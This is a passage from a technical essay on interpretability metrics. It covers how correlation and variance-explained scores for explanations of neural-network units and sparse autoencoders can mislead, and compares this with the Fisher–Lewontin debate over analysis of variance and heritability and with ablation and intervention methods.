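| Share of tokens on which the unit fires | Share of flags that are correct | Correlation | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The correlation falls because the tokens on which the unit doesn't fire increasingly outnumber the rest, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces many errors. For a unit that fires on 1% of tokens, the correlation would return to 0.85 only if the explanation wrongly flagged no more than about 0.2% of the other tokens. Balanced accuracy, by contrast, is 0.925 in every row.

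Top-and-random sampling changes $p$, which can hide differences between units. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of the tokens in random texts and 19% of those in its top-activating texts. If half of the scoring tokens come from each kind of text, the unit fires on 10% of them. Even if the explanation's two error rates are the same in both kinds of text, its correlation is 0.75 on the mixture and 0.36 on random texts alone. If a second unit fires on 0.1% of random tokens and 19.9% of top-activating ones, an explanation with the same error rates would also score 0.75 on the mixture, but only 0.12 on random texts.

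This inflation is separate from the bias towards overly broad explanations, since it occurs even when the scoring texts give the correct rate of false flags. Both effects make it less surprising that Huang and colleagues found high error rates among the explanations with the best published scores.

If a researcher reports $h$, $f$ and $p$, readers can work out the correlation for any other firing rate, provided that the error rates stay the same. They can't work out the error rates from the correlation alone, because many combinations of error rates produce the same correlation.

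### Features with a small share of the variance

The cases above measured how well something predicts a unit's activations. Variance is also used to judge which of the things a network represents are important to it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether variance is a good guide to importance, using small networks whose task they had designed. They define a feature as a property of the input that the network learns to output.

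In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned to report both without errors, even on new data. Lampinen and colleagues then used linear regression to measure how much of the variance in the last layer before the output each feature predicted. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. This roughly tenfold difference doesn't reflect the features' importance to the task, since each feature determines one of the network's two answers.

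The 2024 paper also checked that the network uses the patterns the regression found. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. This reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller change than reversing the answer about the other feature. A later layer can make up for a weak signal with a large weight. If a signal has variance $v$ and the next layer multiplies it by $w$, its contribution to the output has variance $w^2v$, so a signal with a tenth of the variance has the same influence when its weight is about 3.2 times as large.

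Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features first, and features learned first end up with more variance. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more patterns. Features present in 10% of the training examples also received less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network had learned both perfectly. The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. In one experiment, ResNet image networks gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, even though they learned colour more easily.

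The same thing happens in single units. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that most units in the small network respond to the easy feature, and that the easy feature tends to explain more of the variance even in units that carry information about the hard one. An automated explainer would probably describe such a unit in terms of the easy feature. Its explanation could score fairly well without mentioning the hard feature, which the network also needs the unit for.

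The 2025 paper concludes from this only that a researcher who relies on variance may miss something as important as what they find. The easy features that standard analyses pick out do play a causal role, so the researcher can still learn something true about the network. Ignoring variance would not help, because the small network has only two answers to give and can use only two directions of its last layer, and most of the directions with little variance are noise. The paper's extreme case is homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. The calculation is correct, but every intermediate result looks random to an observer without the key. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, but it proves that a system can compute with a quantity that no simple analysis would find in its internal states.

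### Several formulas under one name

In papers on sparse autoencoders, "variance explained" usually refers to how well the autoencoder reconstructs a layer's whole list of activations. The number doesn't depend on any verbal explanation, and researchers calculate it in different ways. Let $x_n$ be the list at token $n$, $\hat{x}_n$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the mean over all tokens. The most direct extension of $R^2$ to lists is

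$$1-\frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses the fraction in this formula, the "fraction of variance unexplained", and notes that it exceeds 1 when the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the mean. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the errors in the numerator instead of their mean square, so it does not count any error that is the same at every token. If every reconstruction were off by the same vector, with squared length equal to the total variance, the first formula would give 0 and the second would give 1.

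Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, noticed a third version of the formula in SAEBench and the library SAELens. Both calculated the ratio of squared error to squared distance from the mean for each token and then averaged the ratios, which gives more weight to tokens close to the mean. For example, if one token has a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 1, the first formula gives 0.89 and the third gives 0.45.

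Heimersheim found the discrepancy after it had distorted one of his own comparisons. He had sorted lists of activations into several thousand clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster. This seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents could match. But he had scored the clusters with one formula and taken the autoencoders' scores from a source that used another. With the same formula for both, clustering explained 72% to 87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than better ones. He regards the corrected result as evidence neither for nor against autoencoders. It does show that sorting activations into groups can explain most of their variance, so a high score alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder's latents are the quantities the network computes with.

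Even with one agreed formula, a single direction can dominate the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few activations are far larger than the rest. In the middle layers of these models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. Let $w_1$ be its share. If an autoencoder reconstructs this component almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained share of the total. If $w_1=0.99$, an autoencoder that misses 30% of the remaining variance still explains 99.7% of the total. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

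Delisle and Tan found the same problem in some published autoencoders. For the Gemma Scope 2 collection, the unexplained share of variance outside the first component was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. For Qwen Scope it was 98.8 times, but the ratio fell to about 1.03 after they excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme values, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Both Qwen Scope ratios are for the same autoencoder but use different sets of activations. The model uses the first component to direct attention, so Delisle and Tan add it back before passing reconstructed activations to the model.

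### Prediction on a stated distribution

A defender of $R^2$ can accept all of this and reply that $R^2$ is a sound measure of prediction on whatever distribution the researcher names. If someone wants to use an explanation to flag ordinary text, the unit's firing rate on ordinary text affects how well that will work. In the table above, the explanation of the unit that fires on 1% of tokens is wrong 85% of the time when it predicts firing, and a correlation of 0.36 fairly reflects that. Correlation also passed the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues because it is sensitive to mistakes about rare events.

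Shalizi prefers mean squared error when the aim is prediction, but for rare units a rule that identifies nothing can score better than an explanation. For the unit that fires on 1% of tokens, a rule that never predicts firing has a mean squared error of 0.01, while the explanation's is 0.05. $R^2$ has the same problem if it is computed from the raw flags, at $-4.1$ for the explanation and slightly below zero for the rule. Correlation avoids the problem by ignoring scale. There are therefore good reasons to prefer correlation for judging predictions about rare units, as long as the researcher states the distribution and compares only scores from similar ones, but a high correlation still doesn't show that what predicts the firing also causes it.

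### A causal R²

Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, propose a version of $R^2$ that does measure causation. The ordinary $R^2$ is the fit of the best predictive model, which is free to use any association between $X$ and $Y$. For the causal $R^2$, the model must match the average effect of $X$ on $Y$ in an experiment. The researcher takes the effect from the experiment, shifts the model so that its average prediction is correct, and then measures its fit in ordinary, non-experimental data. For a single cause with a linear effect, the result is

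$$R^2_{\text{causal}} = R^2 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\,(\beta_P-\beta_C)^2$$

where $\beta_P$ is the slope in the ordinary data and $\beta_C$ the slope in the experiment.

Their example is a large experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned schoolchildren to classes of different sizes. In comparable schools outside the experiment, class size predicts about 8% of the variation in reading scores. But the slope of that relationship is about five times the true effect, because class size is correlated with other things that affect reading. The causal $R^2$ is only about 3%.

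Unlike the ordinary $R^2$, the causal version is zero when $X$ has no effect on $Y$, however well $X$ predicts $Y$, and it generally changes when $X$ and $Y$ are swapped. It can also be negative. If small classes help pupils but schools put struggling pupils in them, a model with the correct effect can predict worse than the plain average. The causal version is never higher than the ordinary $R^2$ on the same data, so a variable that predicts $Y$ poorly can't causally explain much of the existing variation in $Y$. Calculating it requires both experimental data, to find the effect of $X$, and non-experimental data, to find how much $X$ varies and what varies with it.

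The share of variance that a factor causally explains still depends on the population. Stratton and Thor estimate that salt intake causally explains 6.8% of the variation in blood pressure among men and 0.8% among women, although salt raises blood pressure at least as much in women. The estimates differ because men's salt intake varies more, their blood pressure varies less, and women's salt intake tends to be higher where other influences keep their blood pressure low. A doctor would have similar reasons to recommend less salt to men and women.

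A unit in a network has two causal links to measure. The first runs from the text to the activation, and an experiment could measure it by adding the concept to texts or removing it and recording how the activation changes. The second runs from the activation to the output, and an experiment could measure it by intervening on the unit and recording how the output changes. A correlation score from ordinary text sets an upper limit on the causal $R^2$ of the first link, at least if the predictions use no information beyond the concept, but it sets no limit on the second because it is calculated without the output.

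Redundancy complicates the second link. Suppose that five units always have the same activation as each other, that each contributes a fifth of some output, and that nothing else affects the output. Each unit predicts the output perfectly, so its ordinary $R^2$ is 1. An intervention on one unit would find a slope of 0.2 instead of 1, which gives a causal $R^2$ of $1-0.8^2=0.36$. That describes a single unit better, but the five shares add up to 180%, because removing one unit's effect also removes the variance it shares with the other four, so the calculation counts that shared variance more than once.

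## Lewontin's critique of Fisher's analysis of variance

The causal $R^2$ still assigns each cause a share of the variance, and geneticists have argued since the 1930s about what such shares mean. R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist who invented the analysis of variance, used it to estimate how much heredity and environment contribute to differences between individuals. In 1974 the Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that an analysis of variance is not an analysis of causes. Fisher had died in 1962, but he had answered a similar objection from the biologist Lancelot Hogben in 1933.

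### Fisher's partition of variance

In a 1918 paper on the resemblance between relatives, Fisher introduced the term "variance" for the square of the standard deviation. He preferred the square because two independent causes that would produce standard deviations of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ on their own produce a variance of $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ together. Because these variances add, a researcher can assign to the causes what Fisher called "fractions or percentages of the total variance which they together produce" (quoted in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*). For human height, Fisher assigned 54% of the variance to ancestry and nearly all the rest to the reshuffling of genes among siblings. He thought it very unlikely that causes other than heredity accounted for as much as 5%.

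These percentages describe differences within a population, as Fisher knew. Bourrat (2022) points out that Fisher warned in the same paper against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" that obscure the distinction between the individual and the population.

Fisher began to study environmental causes in earnest after 1919, when he joined an agricultural research station. In 1923 he and W. A. Mackenzie reported a trial of 12 potato varieties under different manures. Their report included the first analysis-of-variance table, which divided the variation in yield into parts for variety, manure, differences in how the varieties responded to manure (the interaction), and a remainder. Fisher warned that if the interaction was large, a trial with only one manure could not settle which variety was better in general. In this trial, the interaction was no larger than chance would produce.

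Fisher also defined a gene's effect in explicitly causal terms. In *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, Lee and Chow (2013) explain that he distinguished between the average excess and the average effect of an allele, or version of a gene. The average excess compares people who carry one allele with people who carry the other, so it may reflect anything else that differs between the groups. The average effect is the average change in the trait when an experimenter replaces one allele with the other, "without change in the environment, or the mating system". Lee and Chow argue that Fisher meant the two quantities to express the difference between correlation and causation.

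In their numerical example, the average combines two opposite effects. Each individual has two copies of a gene, and each copy is one of two alleles, $A_1$ or $A_2$. Replacing an $A_1$ with an $A_2$ adds 3 units to the trait if the other copy is $A_1$, and subtracts 2 units if the other copy is $A_2$. In a population with 40 individuals of type $A_1A_1$, 40 of type $A_1A_2$ and 20 of type $A_2A_2$, the average effect is 6/7 of a unit. The calculation weights the two kinds of replacement to preserve how alleles combine into pairs. In a population that mates at random, the same weighting gives $3p_1-2p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two alleles. This is negative once $A_2$ makes up more than 60% of the copies. The average effect is therefore causal, but its size and even its sign depend on the population.

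### Hogben's flies

Hogben held the chair of social biology at the London School of Economics and opposed the eugenics movement that Fisher supported. In February 1933 he wrote to Fisher about two strains of fruit fly with abnormally small eyes. Joseph Krafka had bred both strains at several temperatures and counted the facets in their eyes:

| Strain | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bar | 189 | 74 |
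| Ultra-bar | 52 | 25 |

Hogben imagined a population with equal numbers of flies in all four groups, which has a variance of about 3,906, and asked how much of that variance comes from the environment. The obvious test is to give all the flies the same environment and see how far the variance falls. Raising them all at 25 °C reduces it to 600, but raising them all at 15 °C increases it to 4,692. The same test for heredity is just as ambiguous, since the variance is 3,306 if all the flies are low-bar and 182 if they are all ultra-bar. Hogben saw no reason to prefer one of these figures as the measure of what heredity or environment contributes.

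For this population, an analysis of variance assigns about 55% of the variance to strain, 32% to temperature and 12% to the interaction. Fisher replied that the difficulty came from the choice of scale and that a logarithmic scale suited facet numbers. The data support him. On that scale, the interaction accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, and raising all the flies at either temperature reduces the total variance. Fisher added that nobody was obliged to divide a variance that was hard to divide.

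Fisher remained unimpressed by the general point, and in a later letter that Lee and Chow quote, he wrote that Hogben was making a fuss about the "possible, but unproved, importance" of such interactions. Fisher counted as genetic only what a sum of separate effects could express and counted the interaction as environmental, so large interactions would lead him to understate the role of genes. Hogben instead treated the combination of a particular heredity with a particular environment as a third source of variability.

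Rescaling the values with a logarithm, or any other increasing function, cannot always make the effects add up, because it preserves the order of the values. If one strain had more facets than the other in the cold and fewer in the warmth, that reversal would remain on the new scale. Lewontin built his argument largely on such reversals, although Krafka's two strains do not show one.

### What the partition leaves out

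By 1974, heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences, had become a political subject. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had used high estimates for IQ to argue that better schooling could achieve little. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) attacks the inference that a highly heritable trait will respond little to environmental remedies. A trait with a heritability of 1 can still respond to a simple change in the environment; if it couldn't, Lewontin notes, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

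He begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of what he contributed. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Genes and environment resemble the second pair, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. The analysis of variance avoids the difficulty by asking about deviations from the average:

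$$Y-\mu = (G-\mu) + (E-\mu) + GE + e$$

$Y$ is the individual's trait and $\mu$ is the population mean. $G$ is the average trait of everyone with the same genes (genotype), and $E$ is the average trait of everyone in the same environment. The single term $GE$ is the interaction, and $e$ is everything left over.

Every term in the equation is in units of the trait, and none measures how much genes or environments differ. Lewontin concludes that the equation cannot distinguish a weak cause from one that hardly varies. A trait's genetic variance may be small because no version of the relevant genes makes much difference to the trait, or because everyone in the population has the same version of a gene that matters a great deal. Someone who wants to change the trait needs to know which is the case.

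Lewontin's alternative is the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the outcome for each genotype in each environment. He draws several pairs of curves, including one pair that both rise with temperature but cross. Invented numbers make the consequences easy to follow:

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Genotype 2 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose the genotypes are equally common and spread evenly over the environments. If half of the environments are cold, both genotypes average 5, and genotype accounts for 0% of the variance, temperature for 80% and the interaction for 20%. If 95% of the environments are cold, genotype accounts for 46%, temperature for 43% and the interaction for 11%. A researcher who sampled the mostly cold population would conclude that genotype 1 is better and that genes and temperature act almost independently, although the table is the same in both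 cases.

The environmental variance also depends on how common each genotype is. Suppose one genotype does better as the temperature rises and the other does worse by the same amount. With equal numbers of each, temperature has no average effect, but the environmental variance becomes large if either genotype becomes much more common. Since each component depends on how the other cause is distributed, Lewontin calls the apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion".

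Removing a source of variation therefore need not reduce the total variance. In the evenly mixed population above, the variance is 5. A breeder who kept only genotype 2 would remove all genetic differences and raise the variance to 9, while keeping only genotype 1 would lower it to 1. The breeder could not predict either result from the genetic share of 0%. Jensen had described the genetic variance as what would remain if the environment were constant. Lewontin rejects that description because the remaining variance depends on which environment everyone gets.

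A larger sample would not help, because even an estimate from an entire population would combine the norm of reaction with the current mix of genotypes, the current mix of environments and any tendency for certain genotypes to end up in certain environments. In Lewontin's example of such a tendency, people with certain genes for skin colour face discrimination in hiring and so earn less, and the equation would simply yield the result that economic success is heritable.

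He allows an exception when the curves are parallel, because the difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and an estimate from one population holds in others. Geneticists call such causes additive, but Lewontin doubts the usual reasons for assuming additivity. It is justified as a first approximation only near the population's current average. Finding little interaction in the data isn't enough either, because even crossing curves can look parallel over a narrow range of environments. He had some evidence of crossing curves from Dobzhansky and Spassky, who measured the survival of larvae of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* with different chromosomes at three temperatures. A few types did badly at every temperature, but the survival of most types varied with temperature, and many of their curves crossed.

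### Fertilizer or breed

Shares of variance from an analysis of variance (ANOVA) can be a poor guide to action even in the case Lewontin excepted, where the causes are additive. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, constructs an example with perfectly additive causes. The table gives plant heights for three breeds and three fertilizers.

| Breed | Expensive fertilizer | Average fertilizer | Cheap fertilizer |
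|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| Normal | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Old | 75 | 45 | 15 |

The analysis takes the average for each breed (55, 50 and 45) and squares the distance between that average and the overall mean of 50. It then adds the squares and multiplies by 3, the number of plots per breed, which gives 150. The same calculation for fertilizer gives 5,400, so fertilizer "explains" 97% of the variation.

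Whether a farmer with a limited budget gains more from fertilizer or from breed depends on which changes the farmer can afford. At present, each fertilizer and each breed covers a third of the plants. Suppose the farmer can afford either to put half the plants on expensive fertilizer, with a quarter on each of the other two, or to raise the share of modified plants to two thirds. The fertilizer change adds 7.5 units to the average height, and the breed change adds 2.5. But if the choice is between raising the share of expensive fertilizer to 40% and planting only the modified breed, the fertilizer change adds 3 units and the breed change adds 5. The sums of squares are 5,400 for fertilizer and 150 for breed in both cases.

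Northcott again prefers to compare outcomes against a fixed background, and here the comparison can be with any alternative level of the cause:

$$E(C_1\ \&\ W) - E(C_0\ \&\ W)$$

$E$ is the level of the effect, $C_1$ the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ the alternative level and $W$ the background. Under this definition, fertilizer has no single strength, because its strength depends on $C_0$ and $W$. For a modified plant on expensive fertilizer, the strength is 30 units compared with the average fertilizer and 60 compared with the cheap one. The definition also applies to a single plant, whereas a variance requires a population.

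Additivity keeps these differences constant across breeds, which is why Lewontin exempts it, but the shares of variance can still change. If the farm used average fertilizer everywhere, breed would account for 100% of the variance, yet switching to expensive fertilizer would still add 30 units to every plant. This is the same dependence of $R^2$ on the range of a cause, except that here two causes divide the variance between them.

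### Replies from the defenders

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability against Lewontin since 1993. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) examines four of his replies. Sesardic argues that a local causal claim is still causal, that results carry over to similar environments even without additivity, that additivity is not rare, and that heritability is useful for several kinds of research.

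Oftedal accepts the claim about local causation. To show that genes cause differences in a trait under present conditions, it is enough that changing the genes would make a difference under those conditions. She compares this with pressing a key to move a cursor, where people ask about the key press and take the wiring and software for granted. Sesardic asks about the key press, while Lewontin asks what happens if someone changes the wiring. Oftedal is less convinced that results carry over to similar environments, because for a trait like IQ nobody knows which environments are similar in the ways that matter. She also finds little evidence on either side about whether complex human behaviour is additive.

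Many geneticists have nonetheless worked on the assumption that additive effects dominate. The American animal breeder Jay Lush wrote in 1937 that interactions between heredity and environment were probably small in general. Additive variance can also be large when the underlying mechanism is not additive. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, give the standard formulas for one gene with two alleles in a randomly mating population. Suppose that one allele is completely dominant, so that a single copy has the same effect as two. If $p$ is the share of the dominant allele and $q=1-p$, the additive part of the genetic variance is

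$$\frac{2q}{2q+p}$$

The additive share is 95% when the dominant allele makes up 10% of the gene's copies, 67% at 50% and 18% at 90%. A breeder can predict well from the additive part, and Lewontin counts predicting the effects of selection as a legitimate use of the method. But even an additive share of 95% would not show that a second copy of the allele has any effect.

Another defence concerns correlated genes and environments. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose to assign the variance they share according to what causes the correlation. If a child's genes lead the child to seek out books, and the books raise the child's IQ, the variance belongs to the child's genes. The same holds if a country refuses to send red-haired children to school and their reading suffers. If parents pass on their genes and also fill the house with books, the variance belongs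 to the environment, because the child's own genes did not cause the books to be there. Lynch and Bourrat admit that the red-haired case sounds odd, but they attribute this to a habit of taking "heritable" to mean natural or unchangeable.

Bourrat's summary of the debate also places a 2009 paper by Tal among the causal readings of heritability. The later defences come with conditions that Lewontin could have accepted. According to *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022), heritability in the standard model is how much a trait's variance would change if genetic differences were eliminated, but the analysis of variance gets this effect wrong when genes and environments interact or vary together. In *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, Bourrat treats heritability's dependence on one population as a matter of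 degree, which reflects how stable the relation between cause and effect is when conditions change.

Lei and colleagues change the definition instead. They imagine giving an individual a hypothetical non-identical twin who has a different random draw of genes, $G'$, but exactly the same environment. With $Y(g)$ for the trait that the individual would have with genes $g$, counterfactual heritability is

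$$\xi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(Y(G)-Y(G')\big)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(Y(G)\big)}$$

The twins differ whenever genes matter in the environment they share, so $\xi$ includes the interaction. In one of the paper's examples, a gene raises a trait in some environments and lowers it by the same amount in others. The usual forms of heritability are zero, but $\xi$ is one third if the interaction coefficient is 2. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that $\xi$ still depends on the population, which they regard as appropriate for a population measure. They can usually give only upper and lower bounds for $\xi$, because nobody can observe the same person with two sets of genes.

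Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, extend the same idea to several causes and to machine-learning models. When the causes are independent and fully determine the outcome, the measure equals an index that engineers already use to identify which inputs affect a simulation's output. In one of their examples, the outcome is the product of two independent causes, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Changing either cause alone reverses the outcome's sign, but the outcome is statistically independent of each cause considered separately.

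### The argument applied to a unit

The same kind of product can describe a unit in a network. Let $a$ be a unit that is either off (0) or on (1), with equal probability. Let $c$ be the context, which is 1 or −1 independently of $a$, and let the output be

$$y = a\cdot c$$

For instance, $y$ might be how much higher the network scores "good" than "bad" as the next word, and $c$ might be −1 after a negation and 1 otherwise. The norm of reaction has two lines. With the unit off, $y$ is 0 in both contexts. With the unit on, $y$ is 1 in one context and −1 in the other, so the lines cross.

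Write $m$ for the average of $c$. The average output is 0 with the unit off and $m$ with the unit on, and the variance of these two averages is $m^2/4$. The total variance of the output is $1/2-m^2/4$. The share that an analysis of variance assigns to the main effect of $a$, meaning its average effect over all contexts, is therefore

$$\frac{m^2/4}{1/2-m^2/4}=\frac{m^2}{2-m^2}$$

The table gives this share for different mixes of contexts, along with the counterfactual measure $\xi$ for $a$, which is the main effect plus the interaction.

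| How often $c=1$ | Main effect of $a$ | Main effect of $c$ | Interaction | $\xi$ for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% | 39% | 39% | 61% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The mechanism is $a\cdot c$ in every row, but a researcher with texts from the first row could conclude that the unit has no effect on this output, and one with texts from the last row could conclude that the unit alone controls it. In the last row, $c$ has a share of 0% only because it never varies, and a negation would reverse the unit's effect. The measure $\xi$ avoids the false zero in the first row, but it also changes with the mix of texts.

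The shares of variance do not predict what happens when someone fixes the unit. In the first row, the output has a variance of 1/2, and the main effect of $a$ accounts for none of it. Yet holding the unit on raises the variance to 1, and holding it off reduces it to 0.

Some parts of a network are additive. In a sparse autoencoder, for example, raising one latent by a fixed amount changes the reconstruction in the same way on every text. But later layers process the reconstruction with non-linear operations, so the effect on the network's output can depend on the context, as it does in $a\cdot c$.

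### Activations are not outputs

The analogy with genetics has a large gap, because Lewontin criticised a division of the variance in outcomes, while a correlation score concerns the variance in a unit's activations. An explanation that perfectly predicts when $a$ is on would have a correlation of 1 in every row of the table, whether the main effect of $a$ accounts for all of the output's variance or none of it. For outputs, his argument therefore applies only if someone also correlates the unit with the output over ordinary text and treats the result as a measure of the unit's causal role.

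Lewontin's critique also applies to input claims, with the activation as the trait, the concept as the gene and the surrounding text as the environment. EleutherAI's "stop" latent shows an interaction between concept and surrounding text, because it also needs a preceding "don't" or "won't". The explanation "stop" had a correlation of 0.50 when a quarter of the word's occurrences met that condition. In a collection of texts where 90% of them did, the correlation would be about 0.95, though the latent and the incomplete explanation would be unchanged. The score therefore depends on the collection of texts, just as a heritability estimate depends on the population.

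The other difference from genetics is that networks are easier to experiment on. Lewontin considered norms of reaction for complex human traits impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a range of environments. A researcher can run a network on the same text as often as necessary, set the unit to a different value each time and record the output. Both outcomes are therefore observable, whereas Lei and colleagues can only give bounds because they cannot observe both. The interchange intervention of Huang and colleagues makes much the same comparison as the hypothetical twins: it keeps the text fixed and replaces only the unit's activation with one from a run on another text.

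The comparison is inexact because $\xi$ in its simplest form assumes that genes and environment are independent. A unit's activation and its context both come from the same text, so a transplanted activation may create a combination that rarely occurs in the network. Interventions can still be used to apply Lynch and Bourrat's rule about where shared variance starts. If setting a unit makes later units fire, their effects count as effects of that unit, but setting it doesn't change a unit that merely responds to the same word.

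Measuring a norm of reaction still requires choosing contexts, because there are far too many possible texts to try them all. An experimenter who switches $a$ on in a sample of texts and averages the change in output will find $m$, which is 0 in the first row of the table and 0.9 in the third. That average is causal but local, like Fisher's average effect. Averaging the size of the change without its sign gives 1 in every row, and reporting the change separately for each context would also reveal the reversal.

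The best summary depends on its use, so Sesardic's emphasis on prevailing conditions has some merit. A developer who wants to know what a unit usually does on ordinary text can average over such text, but one who plans to switch the unit on permanently needs results from the contexts in which the edited model will run, including the rare ones.

The effect attributed to a cause also depends on the alternative it is compared with. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) imagines that Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands ready to fire if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot determines whether Moriarty dies if the alternative is that nobody shoots, but not if the alternative is that Watson does. Similarly, a network may contain backup components that take over when an experimenter switches a unit off, so the output may hardly change even though the unit was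 producing it.

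## What ablation and other interventions measure, and where they mislead

The argument for intervening on a unit is that scores comparing an explanation with the unit's activations don't measure the unit's effect on the network's output. On a given text, a neuron's activation depends only on earlier layers, and the neuron affects later layers only through its outgoing weights. If an experimenter reversed the signs of these weights or replaced them with random numbers, the neuron's effect on the output could change in any way, but every such score would stay the same.

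The outgoing weights of OpenAI's periods neuron could therefore entirely determine whether it helps the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. Scoring the neuron's explanation on more texts would not show which it does.

The argument also holds for directions in activation space. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that GPT-2 Small multiplies each layer's 3,072 neuron activations by a matrix with only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on what the layer passes on. A unit along one of these directions could correlate perfectly with a concept, but changing its activation would not change the network's output.

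Training adjusts a neuron's incoming weights according to the neuron's effect on the output, so what activates a neuron is likely to be related to what it does. This may be why correlation and ablation scores roughly agreed in GPT-2 XL. But researchers can only find the neurons where the two are unrelated by intervening on them.

### The ablation score on a worked example

The ablation score brings the outgoing weights back in, because it compares outputs. It is 1 minus a fraction, with the average divergence that simulated activations cause in the numerator and the average divergence that the mean activation causes in the denominator. The divergence in Atkinson and Feucht's formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=(P+Q)/2$, it is

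$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\frac12\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

The divergence is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 bit, its maximum, if no token has a nonzero probability under both. If $P$ gives "the" 90% and "a" 10%, and $Q$ swaps these probabilities, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 90% of tokens, 1 on 9% and 10 on 1%. An explanation covers only the strongest activations, so the simulator predicts 10 on the right 1% of tokens and 0 everywhere else. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.96, because the 1s contribute little to the variance.

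Suppose that the output depends only on whether the activation exceeds 0.5, and that each token placed on the wrong side of this threshold adds one bit to the loss. The true activation exceeds 0.5 on 10% of tokens and the simulated one on only 1%, so the simulation is wrong on 9%. The mean activation is 0.19, which is below the threshold, so replacing every activation with the mean is wrong on 10%. The ablation score is $1-0.09/0.10=0.10$. If the threshold were 5, the simulation would never be wrong and the ablation score would be 1, but the correlation would still be 0.96.

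Because the ablation score is relative, it would still be 0.10 if each wrong token added only a thousandth of a bit to the loss. If the unit has no effect, the score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the effect, so it can't test an output claim.

### Which intervention tests which claim

Importance, mediation and output claims each call for a different intervention.

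| Method | What the experimenter does | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces the activation with a value that carries no information about the text | Importance |
| Ablation score | Replaces the activation with the simulator's prediction | Input claim, with errors weighted by their effect on the output |
| Interchange intervention | Transplants the activation from another text and checks for a predicted answer | Mediation |
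| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | Mediation, for one unit or a whole network |
| Steering | Raises or lowers the activation and examines the output | Output claim |

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, measured the importance of ten neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. He set each neuron's activation to zero and, separately, doubled it, recording how far each change moved the list of 640 numbers that CLIP uses to represent an image. To check his code, he first multiplied each activation by 1 and required the output to match the original to within a millionth. He also measured selectivity, which is how well a neuron's activation separates pictures of its concept from other pictures. All ten neurons had a selectivity of almost exactly 1, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, so they could not be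 ranked by selectivity.

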